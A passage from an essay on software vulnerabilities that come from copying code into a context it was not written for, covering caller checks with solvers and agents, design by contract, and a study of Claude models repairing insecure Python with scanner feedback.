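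To limit false alarms, it discards concerns that apply equally to similar code elsewhere in the project. This is risky if the similar code has the same flaw. In OpenEMR, two pages next to the vulnerable one had no permission check either, so comparing it with them could have made the missing check look normal.

### Checking the callers

*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) adds the step that Creed leaves out. It combines a language model with a solver, a program that searches for values that break a rule. The paper's example is a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that all four exist.

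The model proposes a precondition, and the solver finds a case that meets it but still makes the function fail. No caller in the project could produce that case, so the model tightens the precondition to require that the four bytes be valid memory. The solver confirms that the function is safe whenever this holds. The system then has to show that each caller meets the precondition. If somebody later adds a caller that doesn't, the same check should expose the mismatch.

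The example is invented, and the solver checks only cases up to a chosen size. Permission rules would probably be harder to check than memory, because someone would first have to state formally who may read what.

An agent can also check callers without a solver. *PROBE* (2026), a study of the bugs that coding agents find, gives agents a list of every function's callers and tells them to check that each caller satisfies the function's preconditions. The instructions describe context mismatch well, asking agents to report disagreements between two functions even if neither looks wrong by itself.

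### Writing the assumption into the code

If programmers stated their assumptions in the first place, nobody would have to infer them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Bertrand Meyer's work of 1992 with establishing this practice, known as design by contract. A function states its preconditions, the caller is responsible for meeting them, and a call that breaks one is a bug. With a contract, `get_record` might look like this:

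```
def get_record(user, patient_id):
    require(may_read(user, patient_id))
    return database.find("patients", patient_id)
```

The function now requires the user's identity. Anyone who copied it into a program without a `may_read` function would get an error at once, whereas the original two lines would run without an error.

Eiffel, Meyer's programming language, has contracts built in. According to *Large Language Models and Language Server Protocol* (2026), an Eiffel program checks a function's preconditions before each call during development, but the finished version leaves these checks out. That is reasonable for catching programming mistakes but not enough for security. A developer who tests the page as a patient opening their own record satisfies the condition and sees no error. After release, no check would stop a patient who changes the number in the address. A security check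 therefore has to stay in the finished program unless somebody has proved that every caller satisfies the condition. Eiffel has a tool for such proofs, but it needs contracts written in a particular mathematical form.

A contract is more reliable than Creed's inference because the programmer states what they had in mind, including a company's own rules. But Creed works on existing code whose author wrote nothing down. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026) notes that only a handful of languages have contracts built in, so most code has none. Language models might help to write the missing contracts. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tests whether they can turn informal requirements into contracts, focusing on preconditions, which the earlier work it discusses had left out.

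Contracts also cover only the assumptions that programmers know they are making. The Ariane engineers had considered the horizontal velocity, so they could have written down its limit next to the conversion. A programmer who used MD5 when it was considered safe would not have thought to write down the assumption that nobody could break it.

### Scanning and repairing afterwards

Checking the finished code may catch a flaw, whatever its cause. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested an automatic check on 26 Python tasks with four Claude models: Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. A model writes the code, then reviews it for flaws in a second role. The system adds examples of real vulnerabilities of the same type and advice on writing secure Python, and the model repairs its code. In a second version, the model also receives the findings of two scanners, CodeQL and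 Bandit. Surikov ran each version ten times with each model.

| Model | Findings per program at first | Change after repair | Change with scanner findings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | −49% | −69% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | −54% | −56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | −39% | −56% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | −9% | −29% |
| All four | 1.34 | −42% | −57% |

Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but after the models used scanner findings to repair their code, Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest findings, 0.48 per program. Depending on the model and version, 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a type of finding absent from the first draft, so repaired code needs scanning as much as the original does.

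The second version has an advantage because the model used findings from the same scanners that graded the result, so the first version is the fairer test of whether the repairs made the code safer. Surikov did not run functional tests, so a repair that simply removed a risky feature would count as a success. The scanners also miss flaws that depend on context, such as the missing permission check in `get_record`.

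### Why one measure cannot serve every cause

Andročec's paragraph requires that users can "act only on their own resources". That rule is right for patients using the hospital's new web page. If an agent applied it to `get_record` itself, it would lock out doctors, who need to read other people's records. The general instruction doesn't include the hospital's rule about who may read what. In the OpenEMR task, some models given only general advice made a similar mistake, and seeing the relevant project code helped far more than the advice did.

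A file of security rules might help a model write safer code, but it doesn't remove insecure code nearby that the model can copy. Somebody has to repair that code or keep it out of the model's context.

Combining measures can help if they address different problems. In a small trial by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, fine-tuning with a checklist did better than fine-tuning alone in 76.5% of comparisons, although the fine-tuning and the checklist both mainly teach general good practice. Neither would give a model project-specific information, such as the fact that the old administrator's menu had been doing the permission check.

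Updating copied code from its source doesn't help with a mismatch either. If a developer copied `get_record` from the internal program to a public page and later updated it from that program, they would get the same two lines.
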